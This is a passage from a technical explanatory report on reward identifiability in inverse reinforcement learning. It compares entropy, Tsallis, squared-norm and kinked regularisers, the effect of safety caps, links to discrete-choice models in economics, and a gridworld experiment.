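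Because the demonstrator uses every action, it visits every reachable state. All occupancies are therefore positive, so the deductions w(s,a) in the general formula are zero.

This is also why the entropy penalty has no subgradient on the boundary of the polytope, where some entry of the gradient β log π would be minus infinity.

### Steep regularisers

This argument relied only on the penalty falling infinitely fast when the demonstrator starts to use a neglected action, not on the logarithm itself. In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stated the condition for the penalty f on occupancy measures: f is differentiable in the interior of its domain, and its gradient grows without bound along any sequence that approaches the boundary of the polytope. In 2024, they placed the same condition on the policy penalty Ω and called it steepness. A steep Ω is differentiable wherever all actions have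 positive probability, and its gradient grows without bound as any probability goes to zero.

Every steep regulariser identifies the reward up to shaping. To prove this, suppose that the demonstrator's distribution p in some state it visits gives an action probability zero. Move p a small step towards the uniform distribution u, to p + ε(u − p). The average of Q changes by ε(u − p)ᵀQ, which is a fixed multiple of ε. The slope of Ω along this path goes to minus infinity as ε goes to zero. If Ω is a sum with one term per action, this is because the terms for the missing actions have infinite slope and the others don't. For other convex penalties, it follows from a theorem in R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's textbook *Convex Analysis* (1970). The penalty therefore falls by more than any fixed multiple of ε, so a small enough step improves the objective, which contradicts p being optimal.

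So the demonstrator uses every action and therefore visits every reachable state, which leaves no deductions. Because Ω is differentiable at such a policy, it has a single subgradient there, the vector t. Every feasible reward is then t plus a shaping term, as with entropy, except that t is no longer β log π.

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe identifiability up to shaping as a consequence of entropy regularisation that may fail for other penalties. Their corollary covers all steep penalties, and in 2024 they cite it as an extension of the entropy theorem. The abstract and the corollary are compatible, since many other penalties do fail, but someone who reads only the abstract could conclude that entropy is the only penalty that gives identifiability up to shaping.

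If the penalty is also strictly convex, each reward has one optimal occupancy measure, and each occupancy measure with only positive entries is optimal for one class of rewards that differ only by shaping.

Steepness has two limits. First, it removes only the deductions for unused actions. If the demonstrator also obeys a safety constraint, the constraint can hide part of the reward even under entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with the one-state example by capping the probability of the second action at 75%. Without the cap, the demonstrator would choose that action 88% of the time, so with the cap it chooses it 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the cap computes a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1, when the true gap is 2. An observer who knows about the cap can conclude only that the gap is at least log 3.

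The second is that a steep penalty guarantees, before anyone has seen the behaviour, that the demonstrator will use every action and visit every state. A differentiable penalty that isn't steep also identifies the reward up to shaping if the demonstrator happens to do this, as in the earlier calculation with the squared-norm penalty, where all four probabilities were positive.

### Sorting regularisers by their slope at zero

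Most penalties in use have the form Ω(p) = Σₐ φ(p(a)), with the same φ for each action. Whether such a penalty is steep depends only on the slope of φ as the probability goes to zero. In the table, p is a single probability, p₀ is the probability that a reference policy gives the same action, and 3.14 stands for the circle constant because π already denotes the policy.

| Regulariser | Term φ(p) for one action | Slope at p = 0 | Steep? |
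|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Shannon entropy | p log p | −∞ | yes |
| Relative entropy to a reference policy | p log(p/p₀) | −∞ | yes, if p₀ > 0 |
| Negative Tsallis entropy, 0 < q < 1 | −p^q/(1 − q) | −∞ | yes |
| Negative Tsallis entropy, q > 1 | p^q/(q − 1) | 0 | no |
| Half the squared norm | p²/2 | 0 | no |
| Exponential | −p(e − e^p) | 1 − e ≈ −1.72 | no |
| Cosine | −p cos(3.14p/2) | −1 | no |
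| Sine | −p(1 − sin(3.14p/2)) | −1 | no |

Relative entropy penalises the demonstrator for departing from a reference policy π₀, which may represent a habit or a default. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that its gradient is β log(π/π₀), so the observer can infer how much better an action is by comparing how often the demonstrator takes it with how often the reference policy would. The reference policy must give every action positive probability, because the penalty for taking an action with zero probability under π₀ is infinite, and the demonstrator would avoid that action whatever its reward.

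In the Tsallis family, Shannon entropy is the case q = 1, which is the boundary between two kinds of penalty. As p approaches zero, the slope of φ, qp^(q−1)/(q − 1), goes to minus infinity for q below 1 and to zero for q above 1. When q is only slightly above 1, this difference matters only for large gaps in return. With q = 1.01 and two actions, the demonstrator drops the worse action only when its return falls short by at least q/(q − 1) = 101. For smaller gaps, the observer learns as much as with a steep penalty.

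Yang and colleagues proposed the exponential, cosine and sine penalties in 2019. Entropy is the average of log(1/p), and these penalties replace log(1/p) with a function that stays finite at p = 0. The slope of φ at zero is minus that function's value there, so it is finite too. The sine penalty isn't convex when there are three or more actions, because its curvature in a single probability turns negative above about 0.69 and, near a policy that almost always takes one action, the other terms can't offset this. The general characterisation of feasible rewards therefore doesn't apply to the sine penalty with three or more actions.

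Adding any amount of entropy to a differentiable convex penalty with finite slopes makes it steep. By the theorem, half the squared norm plus 0.001 Σₐ p(a) log p(a) therefore identifies the reward up to shaping. But with two actions and a gap of 2, the demonstrator takes the worse action with a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so no record of behaviour would ever contain that action. Steepness determines what an observer could learn from the exact policy, which may be far more than anyone could learn from data.

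### Recovering a reward gap without logarithms

The Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2 shows how the inversion works for a steep penalty other than entropy. In their 2024 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the penalty as −2τ(Σₐ √p(a) − 1), with a positive constant τ, and note that researchers often use it in algorithms for multi-armed bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. The optimal policy is

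π(a|s) = ( τ/(x(s) − Q(s,a)) )²,

where x(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The demonstrator has to solve an equation to find x(s), but the observer does not. Taking the square root and rearranging gives Q(s,a) = x(s) − τ/√π(a|s), and x(s) cancels when we compare two actions.

For two actions and τ = 1, let p be the probability of the better one. The gap between their returns is then

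1/√(1 − p) − 1/√p.

With rewards 0 and 2 in a single state, the demonstrator chooses the first action with probability 0.107 and the second with probability 0.893. Inserting these probabilities gives 3.06 − 1.06 = 2.00, so the observer recovers the reward gap, just as with entropy.

The difference between penalties is clearer at larger gaps. The next table gives the probability that the demonstrator takes the worse of two actions.

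| Gap in return | Entropy, β = 1 | Tsallis, q = 1/2, τ = 1 | Half the squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.335 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.107 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0083 | 0 |

Under entropy, the probability of a bad action shrinks exponentially with the gap. Under this Tsallis penalty it shrinks only as the inverse square of the gap, so a demonstrator takes an action that is worse by 10 about once in 120 decisions, compared with once in 22,000 under entropy. This makes large gaps easier to estimate from a limited record. Under the squared norm, gaps of 2 and 10 produce the same behaviour, so no amount of data would distinguish them.

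### Is strong convexity enough?

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) make a stronger claim in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study several demonstrators who share one reward but act in different environments. Their main results assume entropy regularisation, but they state in an appendix that these results hold for any strongly convex, differentiable penalty on the policy. Half the squared norm is strongly convex and differentiable, yet it can leave the size of a gap completely undetermined, so the argument must depend on a further condition.

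Their derivation starts from the convex conjugate of Ω, the function

Ω*(q) = max over distributions p of qᵀp − Ω(p).

The gradient ∇Ω* maps a vector of returns to the optimal distribution over actions. Strong convexity of Ω ensures that this gradient exists, a fact that Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin used in their theory of regularised decision processes. Rolland and colleagues then correctly observe that subtracting the same number from all returns in a state doesn't change the distribution. Finally, they treat ∇Ω as the inverse of ∇Ω* to recover the returns from the policy.

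This step is valid only where the policy has no zeros. With two actions and half the squared norm as the regulariser, the returns (0, 2) and (0, 5) both lead to the policy (0, 1), so the map from returns to policies has no inverse there. The gradient ∇Ω at (0, 1) is (0, 1), which gives only the smallest gap between the two returns that would explain the behaviour. Strong convexity ensures that the reward determines the policy, but recovering the reward from the policy, up to shaping, requires steepness or a demonstrator that happens to use every action.

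There is also a smaller error, which affects policies without zeros. Even for these, ∇Ω recovers the returns only up to a number that may differ from state to state. The final equation in the appendix is

∇Ω(π)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s),

where v is the value function. The correct left-hand side is t(s,a), which also contains the state's penalty and subtracts the average gradient. Under entropy, the two differ by the constant β, which is harmless. Under other penalties, the difference can vary between states and change the behaviour.

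In the two-state example with half the squared norm, setting v to zero in the appendix equation gives the reward (1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 1/4). Under this reward, the demonstrator's policy of tossing a coin in A and staying in B with probability 3/4 has a return of 0.61 from B and 0.54 from A. Moving from A to B is then better than staying in A by about 0.04, so the coin toss is not optimal, although it is optimal under the reward t from the earlier calculation.

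Both problems are easy to fix. If we assume that every demonstrator uses all actions and replace ∇Ω(π) with t, the rest of the argument holds, because Rolland and colleagues' conditions concern only the shaping terms in the different environments. They were partly aware of the limitation, since they exclude demonstrators that always take the best action, or do so except for occasional random choices. They explain that such policies reveal which action is best but not by how much. However, a demonstrator with a squared-norm penalty can produce the same kind of policy, and the appendix does not exclude it. The main theorems are unaffected because they use entropy.

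### Random taste shocks in economics

Economists study the same inverse problem under the name structural estimation, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also mention. They usually explain random behaviour by random shocks rather than by a penalty. In their models, the decision-maker draws a shock for each action, adds it to the action's return and picks the action with the highest total. The decision-maker knows the shocks but the observer doesn't, so the choices look random to the observer.

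With two actions, random shocks and a convex penalty are interchangeable explanations of behaviour. Let F(x) be the probability that the shock to the worse action exceeds the shock to the better one by less than x. The decision-maker picks the better action with probability p = F(gap), and an observer who knows F recovers the gap as F⁻¹(p). A demonstrator with a convex penalty instead chooses p so that the penalty's slope at p equals the gap. The behaviour is the same if this slope is F⁻¹(p).

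We can therefore look up the shocks that correspond to each penalty:

- For entropy with β = 1, the difference between the shocks follows the logistic distribution, as it does when each shock is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. This is the logit model, the most common model of discrete choice.
- For Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2, the difference has much heavier tails, and the probability that it exceeds a large number x is roughly 1/x².
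- For half the squared norm, the difference is uniform between −1 and 1. If the gap is larger than 1, no shock can overturn it, and the decision-maker never picks the worse action.

Shocks with unbounded support thus have the same effect as a steep regulariser. If shocks can be arbitrarily large, every action is sometimes the best one, and the choice probabilities determine the gaps in value between actions. The normally distributed shocks that produce the probit model are also unbounded, so a probit decision-maker is as identifiable as a logit one, even though its penalty has no simple formula.

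With more than two actions, shocks and penalties are linked through the expected maximum W(Q) = E[maxₐ (Q(a) + shock(a))], a convex function of the returns. Its gradient is the vector of choice probabilities, and its convex conjugate is the penalty. Chiong, Galichon and Shum used this duality in *Duality in Dynamic Discrete-Choice Models* (2016) to recover payoffs from choice probabilities. Every distribution of shocks therefore gives a penalty, but Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that with four or more actions, some steep convex penalties correspond to no distribution of shocks. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki avoid this issue in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (2015) by starting from the penalty, which they model as a sum of convex functions of the individual choice probabilities.

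### Infinitely many states and actions

So far the number of states and actions has been finite, but many applications have continuous ones, such as the angle of a steering wheel, and a finite horizon, meaning a finite number of decisions. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues used linear algebra in *Learning true objectives* (2024) to characterise identifiability under entropy for finite-horizon problems. In 2026, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extended the entropy theorem to finite-horizon problems with very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

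In this setting, the reward and the potential can both change from one time step to the next. A shaping term at time t has the form ψₜ(s) − E[ψₜ₊₁(s′)], where the potential after the last step is zero. The policy has a density over actions in place of the probabilities π(a|s). Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula again shows that if two rewards lead to the same density, they differ by a shaping term whose potential is the difference between their value functions.

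The value of a density at a single point has no observable meaning. If someone changes the reward only for turning the wheel by exactly 10 degrees, the behaviour stays the same, because the demonstrator picks that exact angle with probability zero. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore gives two versions of the result. Two rewards produce the same density everywhere exactly when they differ by shaping. They produce the same distribution of trajectories, which is all an observer could see, exactly when they differ by shaping plus arbitrary changes on events of probability zero.

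These probability-zero events are the same for all entropy-regularised demonstrators in a given environment, because the softmax density is positive and finite everywhere for any bounded reward. An observer can therefore tell in advance which parts of the reward will stay hidden. With finitely many states and actions, these are only the rewards in unreachable states.

The paper also applies the theorem to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, where the observer only has to find the weights. A change to the weights has no effect on behaviour exactly when it alters the reward by a shaping term, up to events of probability zero. These changes are also the directions in which the optimal regularised return, as a function of the weights, has no curvature. The directions are the same for all weights, so an observer can compute the curvature at any convenient choice, such as zero, and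 find out which combinations of weights demonstrations could reveal before collecting any demonstrations.

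## How does identification fail with squared-norm, sparse or absent regularisers?

An entropy penalty identifies the reward up to shaping because the demonstrator uses every action and the penalty has a single slope at the demonstrator's policy. Other penalties can lack either property. Half the squared norm and sparse Tsallis entropy are differentiable, but under them the demonstrator stops using an action once its return is low enough, and the policy then doesn't show how much lower the return is. A penalty with a kink can leave part of the reward unidentified even when the demonstrator uses every action.

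### Two actions and a squared-norm penalty

In the one-state example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, with rewards 0 and 2, a demonstrator with the squared-norm penalty always takes the second action. To find the other rewards that fit this behaviour, let p be the probability of the second action, and let the gap be its reward minus that of the first. Apart from a constant, the demonstrator maximises

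gap · p − ½( p² + (1 − p)² ).

The derivative is gap + 1 − 2p, so the best policy is

p = (1 + gap)/2,

cut off at 0 and 1. If the gap is 0.5, the demonstrator takes the second action 75% of the time, and an observer who knows this frequency can solve for the gap. At a gap of 1, p reaches 1, and it stays there for every larger gap. With rewards 0 and 2 the formula gives 1.5, so the cut-off applies and the policy is (0, 1).

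The general description of the feasible reward set gives the same result. The gradient of the penalty at (0, 1) is (0, 1), which has a gap of 1. The deduction for the unused first action can widen this gap without limit, so gaps of 1, 2 and 1,000 are all consistent with the behaviour.

The cut-off exists because the slope of the squared-norm penalty, 2p − 1, rises only to 1 as p increases. When the gap is larger than 1, the demonstrator chooses p = 1, and the amount by which the gap exceeds 1 has no effect on behaviour. Under entropy with β = 1, the slope is log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit, so every gap leads to a different p. Multiplying the squared-norm penalty by α makes the demonstrator drop the worse action at a gap of α instead of 1.

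### Sparse Tsallis entropy

The same penalty appears in robotics under another name. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, proposed rewarding an agent for the average of ½(1 − π(a|s)). In a single state this bonus is

½( 1 − Σₐ p(a)² ),

so the corresponding penalty is half the squared norm minus the constant ½. A constant penalty changes no policy. It lowers the gradient reward t by ½ everywhere, which is a special case of shaping, so the feasible reward set is also the same. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) places this bonus in the Tsallis family as the case q = 2 with a scaling factor of one half.

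Lee and colleagues derived the optimal policy. With weight α on the bonus and Q(s,a) again the regularised return from taking action a first, it is

π(a|s) = max( Q(s,a)/α − θ(s), 0 ),

where the threshold θ(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Geometrically, the demonstrator divides its returns by α and picks the probability distribution closest to the result. The usual name for this is the sparsemax policy, by analogy with softmax.

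Suppose α = 1 and a state has three actions. The first two have returns of 1 and 0.8, and the third's return varies.

| Return of the third action | Probabilities of the three actions |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| −10 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |

In the last three rows, an observer can still infer that the first action is better than the second by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The observer learns only that the third action's return is at most 0.4. In general, an unused action is worse than a used action a by at least α times π(a|s), because the used action's return is exactly that far above the threshold.

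Sparse policies are attractive for imitation because they can give bad actions zero probability, but this also prevents the reward from being fully identified. Lee and colleagues worried that softmax policies spread too much probability over bad actions when there are many of them. If one action has a return of 2 and a hundred others have a return of 0, an entropy-regularised agent with β = 1 takes the good action only 7% of the time, while a sparsemax agent with α = 1 always takes it. They also proved that the loss in return from their penalty stays below a constant as the number of actions grows, whereas the loss from entropy grows logarithmically.

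Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, used this penalty in an imitation method that achieved higher average returns than earlier methods on four simulated control tasks. This is evidence that the penalty helps an agent copy behaviour, but returns do not show whether the method found the demonstrator's reward. Their derivation contains the ambiguity. It requires each occupancy to be non-negative and attaches a non-negative multiplier to each of these constraints. Solving their optimality condition for the reward turns these multipliers into the deductions w(s,a), but Lee and colleagues used the condition to find the policy for a given reward.

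*Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes q as a dial from dense to sparse policies, and at large q the policy approaches one that always takes the best action. Identifiability, however, depends on whether an action's probability is exactly zero. With two actions, the worse one's probability reaches zero when the gap is q/(q − 1), which approaches 1 as q grows, so a smaller gap can still be recovered in principle from a nearly greedy policy. With q = 101, for example, the demonstrator takes the worse action 0.7% of the time if the gap is 0.5, and 0.5% of the time if it is 0.6.

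### A demonstrator that never leaves B

In the running example with states A and B, the demonstrator tosses a coin in A and always stays in B, and the discount factor is ½. Under the penalty ½Σₐ p(a)², the formula for the gradient reward gives:

| | (A, stay) | (A, move) | (B, stay) | (B, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty Ω in the state | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
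| Reward t | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

To verify that the policy is optimal for t, note first that the demonstrator's reward equals its penalty in each state, so both states have a value of zero. It remains to check that no choice in a single state does better than zero when the future is worth zero. In A, both actions pay 1/4 and the penalty is smallest, also 1/4, when the demonstrator tosses a coin. In B, an agent that moves with probability x collects

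½(1 − x) − ½x − ½( (1 − x)² + x² ) = −x²,

which is largest at x = 0.

Subtracting w from the reward for moving out of B changes the expression to −x² − wx, and x = 0 remains the best choice for any positive w. The rewards (1/4, 1/4, 1/2, −1/2) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2, −100) therefore produce the same behaviour. Raising the last entry above −1/2 would make the demonstrator leave B occasionally, so −1/2 is the highest value that fits this behaviour while the other three entries stay fixed.

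Unlike shaping, this ambiguity affects comparisons between agents even if the environment never changes. An agent that always moves spends a third of its time on that action. It scores −1/2 after penalties under t, but about −33.7 with the reward of −100. An observer therefore cannot tell from the demonstrator's behaviour how much worse this agent is than the demonstrator.

### Counting dimensions

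The dimension of the feasible reward set is the number of independent changes to the reward that leave the behaviour optimal. If the penalty is differentiable at the demonstrator's policy, and the demonstrator visits all n states but leaves z of the nk state-action pairs unused, the dimension is n + z. With a steep regulariser, z is always zero, so the dimension is n.

To prove this, recall that every feasible reward is t plus a shaping term, minus deductions on the unused pairs. Shaping contributes n free numbers, the values of η, and the deductions contribute z more. The total is n + z unless some shaping term can be undone by changing rewards on unused pairs alone. Such a shaping term would have to be zero on every used pair. Since the demonstrator uses at least one action a in each state s, this would mean

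η(s) = γE[η(s′)],

where the expectation is over the next state after taking a. At the state where |η| is largest, the right-hand side is at most γ times that maximum. As γ is less than one, the maximum must be zero, so η is zero everywhere and there is no overlap. The deductions cannot be negative, which removes half of each direction but does not reduce the dimension.

In the example with A and B, n = 2 and z = 1, so the set has dimension 3 in the four-dimensional space of rewards. A deterministic policy uses one action per state and leaves z = n(k − 1) pairs unused, so the set has dimension nk, the same as the whole reward space. With 36 states and four actions, the dimension is 144, compared with 36 under entropy.

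Adding a little noise to all 144 rewards does not change a deterministic squared-norm demonstrator's policy if every unused action falls short by more than the minimum. Under entropy, almost any noise changes the policy, because the feasible rewards form a 36-dimensional affine subspace of the 144-dimensional space and a random step almost never stays within it.

The dimension also depends on which action probabilities are exactly zero. In the example with one state, p = 0.999 implies a gap of 0.998, while p = 1 allows any gap of 1 or more. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) similarly concludes that, for demonstrators without a regulariser, learning the feasible reward set efficiently requires knowing exactly which actions the demonstrator uses in every state.

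### Comparison with no regulariser

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all rewards that make a given policy optimal when the demonstrator simply maximises reward. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and the demonstrator always takes the action a₁. As Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives from the conditions for optimality, the reward is then feasible exactly when

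Σ P(s′|s,a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

for every state s and action a, where V is the value of the demonstrator's policy and the sums run over s′. In words, a₁ always leads to successors at least as good as any other action's.

For rewards that also depend on the action, Metelli and colleagues proved an explicit version in 2021, cited in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024). Every feasible reward is a shaping term minus non-negative deductions on unused actions. This is the general formula with a subgradient of zero. The feasible rewards form a cone, since multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number gives another feasible reward.

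For the same policy, the squared-norm set is this cone moved by t, so the two sets have the same shape and dimension but a different position. In the example, we can see the move by eliminating η from the formulas:

| Behaviour | Condition without a regulariser | Condition with half the squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss in A | r(A,move) + r(B,stay) − 2r(A,stay) = 0 | the same expression = 1/4 |
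| Always staying in B | 2r(B,stay) − r(A,stay) − r(B,move) ≥ 0 | the same expression ≥ 5/4 |

The condition for B now includes a margin. An unregularised demonstrator stays in B if the Q-value of staying is at least that of moving, where Q includes future values and penalties. With the penalty, the Q-value of staying must be higher by at least 1. The margin in the table is 5/4 because the state values also include penalties, which are 1/2 per step in B but only 1/4 in A.

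For a deterministic policy, the penalty is ½ in every state, so it cancels when we compare actions. A reward is feasible under half the squared norm exactly when the demonstrator's action in each state has an unregularised return at least 1 higher than that of every alternative. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that in finite-horizon problems without a regulariser, any strictly positive margin makes the demonstrator's policy the only optimal one. Ng and Russell had proposed a heuristic for choosing among rewards, which prefers those that separate the observed policy most clearly from others. Assuming that the demonstrator optimises with a squared-norm penalty already implies a minimum separation.

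This margin rules out a constant reward, which makes both expressions in the table zero. Zero is enough without a regulariser but satisfies neither condition with one. As under entropy, a constant reward can explain only a demonstrator that chooses uniformly at random in every state.

Jeon and colleagues present regularisation as the way to avoid such degenerate solutions. It does exclude them, because it makes the optimal policy unique, but it does not limit how many rewards lead to the same policy. In the example, the penalty rules out the constant rewards but still permits every reward below −1/2 for moving out of B.

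The penalty also makes the frequencies of the actions that the demonstrator uses informative about the reward. In a one-state problem with two actions and no regulariser, an agent that takes the first action 75% of the time must be indifferent between them, and so must one that takes it 50% of the time. With half the squared norm as the regulariser, the reward gap between the actions is 0.5 for the first agent and zero for the second. For unused actions, the regulariser adds only the margin.

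### Limiting the hidden deductions

An observer who knows that rewards lie in a limited range can bound the deductions. Poiani and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, which makes no difference for an unregularised demonstrator because the scale of its reward is arbitrary. With a penalty, the range does narrow the possible rewards. In the one-state example, a demonstrator that never takes the first action must have a gap of at least α, and the range limits the gap to 1. The gap is therefore exactly 1 when α = 1, but can be anything from 0.1 to 1 when α = 0.1.

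Poiani and colleagues also propose learning from less capable agents, such as amateur racing drivers alongside professionals. The observer sees each agent's behaviour and knows an upper limit on how far the agent's return falls below the demonstrator's. If a weaker agent takes an action that the demonstrator avoids, and the agent's return is not much lower, that action cannot be very bad. Each weaker agent adds linear constraints on the deductions, but only for actions it takes and the demonstrator does not.

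Their results concern unregularised demonstrators, but the idea carries over. In the example with A and B, take any feasible reward with a deduction w for moving out of B. The agent that always moves falls short of the demonstrator by

½ + w/3,

where ½ is its average divergence from the demonstrator and 1/3 is its share of time spent moving out of B. If the observer knows that the shortfall is at most 1, w is at most 1.5. Relative to t, the reward for leaving B then lies between −2 and −1/2. The difficulty is obtaining such a limit, because the shortfall is in the same units as the reward the observer is trying to find. For racing drivers, lap times might provide it. In many other cases the observer would need some knowledge of the true reward already.

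### Kinks in the penalty

Unused actions are not the only source of ambiguity. Return to one state with two actions, and add

c‖p − (½, ½)‖₁ = 2c|p − ½|

to half the squared norm, where p on the left is the vector of action probabilities, p on the right is the probability of the second action, and c is positive. The penalty now has a kink at the uniform policy. It could describe a demonstrator that chooses at random by default and pays a price for departing from this habit, however slightly.

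With x = p − ½, the demonstrator maximises, apart from a constant,

gap · x − x² − 2c|x|.

The kink adds 2c to the penalty for each unit that x moves away from 0 in either direction, so the demonstrator departs from x = 0 only if the gap is larger than 2c in absolute value. All gaps from −2c to 2c produce the uniform policy. Beyond this range, the demonstrator behaves as if the gap were 2c closer to zero, and it drops the worse action once the absolute gap reaches 1 + 2c. The table uses c = 1/4 and also shows the effect of adding the same kink to the entropy penalty with β = 1. Each entry is the probability of the better action.

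| Gap | Half the squared norm | Half the squared norm with kink | Entropy with kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |

The last column shows that identification can fail even when the demonstrator uses every action. Entropy with a kink is strictly convex and has infinite slope at zero, so the demonstrator takes both actions whatever the gap. But an observer who sees the uniform policy cannot distinguish a gap of 0.5 from a gap of −0.5, and so cannot tell which action is better. This is why the definition of steepness requires the penalty to be differentiable as well as infinitely steep at the edge.

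The subgradients at the kink have a limited range, so the observer knows that the gap is at most 2c. The gap for an unused action has no such limit. A kink also matters only when the demonstrator's policy lies exactly on it. At any other policy with positive probabilities, the penalty has a single slope and the observer can recover the gap.

### When a non-steep regulariser identifies the reward

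Without a kink, half the squared norm still identifies the reward up to shaping if the demonstrator happens to take every action in every state. How often this happens depends on the returns and on the number of actions. If a sparsemax demonstrator uses all k actions, its policy is

π(a|s) = 1/k + ( Q(s,a) − Q̄(s) )/α,

where Q̄(s) is the average return of the actions. An observer can infer the gap between two actions by multiplying the difference in their probabilities by α. The formula gives positive probabilities only if the worst action is less than α/k below the average. With α = 1 the limit is 0.5 for two actions, 0.25 for four and 0.01 for a hundred. Full identification therefore becomes rarer as the number of actions grows, unless the returns are nearly equal or the demonstrator puts a large weight on the penalty.

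The weight is a property of the demonstrator, so the observer cannot raise it to get more informative behaviour. But the observer can see from the policy whether any probabilities are zero. If none are, the policy is just as informative as it would be under a steep regulariser. If some are, the corresponding rewards have only an upper limit once η is fixed.

### Safety constraints

A safety constraint can make part of the reward unrecoverable even with entropy regularisation. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's one-state example, the two actions have rewards 0 and 2, and capping the second action's probability at 3/4 makes the optimal policy (1/4, 3/4). The policy would be the same for any rewards where the second exceeds the first by at least log 3 (about 1.1).

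This range follows from the general theorem. The gradient of the entropy penalty at this policy is about (−0.39, 0.71), and its entries differ by log 3. The cost vector of the cap is (0, 1) because only the second action counts towards it. While the cap binds, the observer can add any non-negative multiple of this vector to the reward.

The paper also proves that, for any strictly convex penalty, a constrained demonstrator behaves like an unconstrained one whose reward is reduced by a multiple of the cost. In the example, the reduction is 2 − log 3, or about 0.9, per use of the second action, which lowers the gap from 2 to log 3. An observer who ignores the cap reproduces the behaviour perfectly but mistakes the cap for a weaker preference.

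Without a regulariser, ignoring the cap loses even more information about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards of 0 and 1 with the same cap, which again lead to the policy (1/4, 3/4). The constraint's Lagrange multiplier is 1, so both adjusted rewards are zero and every policy is optimal for them. An observer who assumes an unconstrained reward maximiser would conclude that the demonstrator is indifferent, although it prefers the second action as strongly as the rewards allow.

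In larger problems, a binding cap usually leaves less of the reward unidentified than a set of unused actions does. The cap adds one direction to the feasible reward set, whereas the unused actions add one each. With 36 states, four actions, entropy and two independent binding caps, the feasible set has dimension 38. With the same numbers of states and actions but no caps, the dimension is 144 for a deterministic squared-norm demonstrator.

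### The 2023 gridworld test

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of safety constraints in a gridworld of 36 cells, where an agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It reaches the intended cell 90% of the time and otherwise ends up in a random neighbouring cell. The demonstrator receives a reward of 0.5 in two cells and nothing elsewhere. The agent may spend at most 0.02 of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas.

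They gave the learning algorithm the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure, so the test has no sampling error. They compared two classes of reward that depend only on the cell. The smaller class allows non-zero rewards only in the 20 boundary cells, which include the two rewarded ones. The larger allows a different reward in each of the 36 cells. They also compared an algorithm that accounted for the caps with one that did not.

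The theory predicts that only the smaller class identifies the reward exactly. Its rewards share no direction with shaping or with the costs of the caps, so adding any combination of these to one reward in the class cannot turn it into another. The larger class contains the constant reward, which is a form of shaping. It also contains the cost vectors, since each equals 1 in the cells of a restricted area and 0 elsewhere. While a cap binds, raising the rewards inside its area does not change behaviour, so an algorithm that uses the larger class cannot rule out higher rewards there.

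The researchers trained a new agent on each recovered reward, first with the caps in place and then without them. They measured how much regularised return it lost and the sum of absolute differences between its occupancy measure and that of an agent trained on the true reward.

| Learning algorithm | Occupancy error, caps in place | Lost return, caps in place | Occupancy error, caps lifted | Lost return, caps lifted |
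|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the caps, boundary rewards | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Knows the caps, all-cell rewards | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the caps, boundary rewards | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the caps, all-cell rewards | 0.0093 | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The first two rows match the prediction. Both rewards reproduce the constrained behaviour almost perfectly, but without the caps, the error with the larger class grows by a factor of about 12,000 while the error with the smaller class remains negligible. Even the larger error is modest in absolute terms, since an occupancy error of 0.021 means that the two agents allocate about 1% of their time differently.

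Ignoring the caps causes much greater errors, equivalent to 12% to 14% of the agent's time once the caps are gone. The boundary class cannot represent a penalty for entering the restricted areas, which helps to explain why it fits poorly even with the caps in place. The larger class can represent that penalty, so an exact fit exists, and the remaining error of 0.0093 presumably comes from the optimisation. Despite the good fit, the reward recovered with the larger class loses the most return of the four after the caps are lifted, because it still includes the penalty from the old constraints.

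The paper reports experimental results only for entropy regularisation, in one environment with one true reward. These results support the analysis of safety constraints but do not test what happens with unused actions or kinks. The evidence for those cases is the theorem and small worked examples. The paper's code includes an algorithm that works directly with occupancy measures and accepts any convex penalty, so the same gridworld could be used to test a squared-norm regulariser.

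## What goes wrong if the analyst assumes a different regulariser from the demonstrator's?

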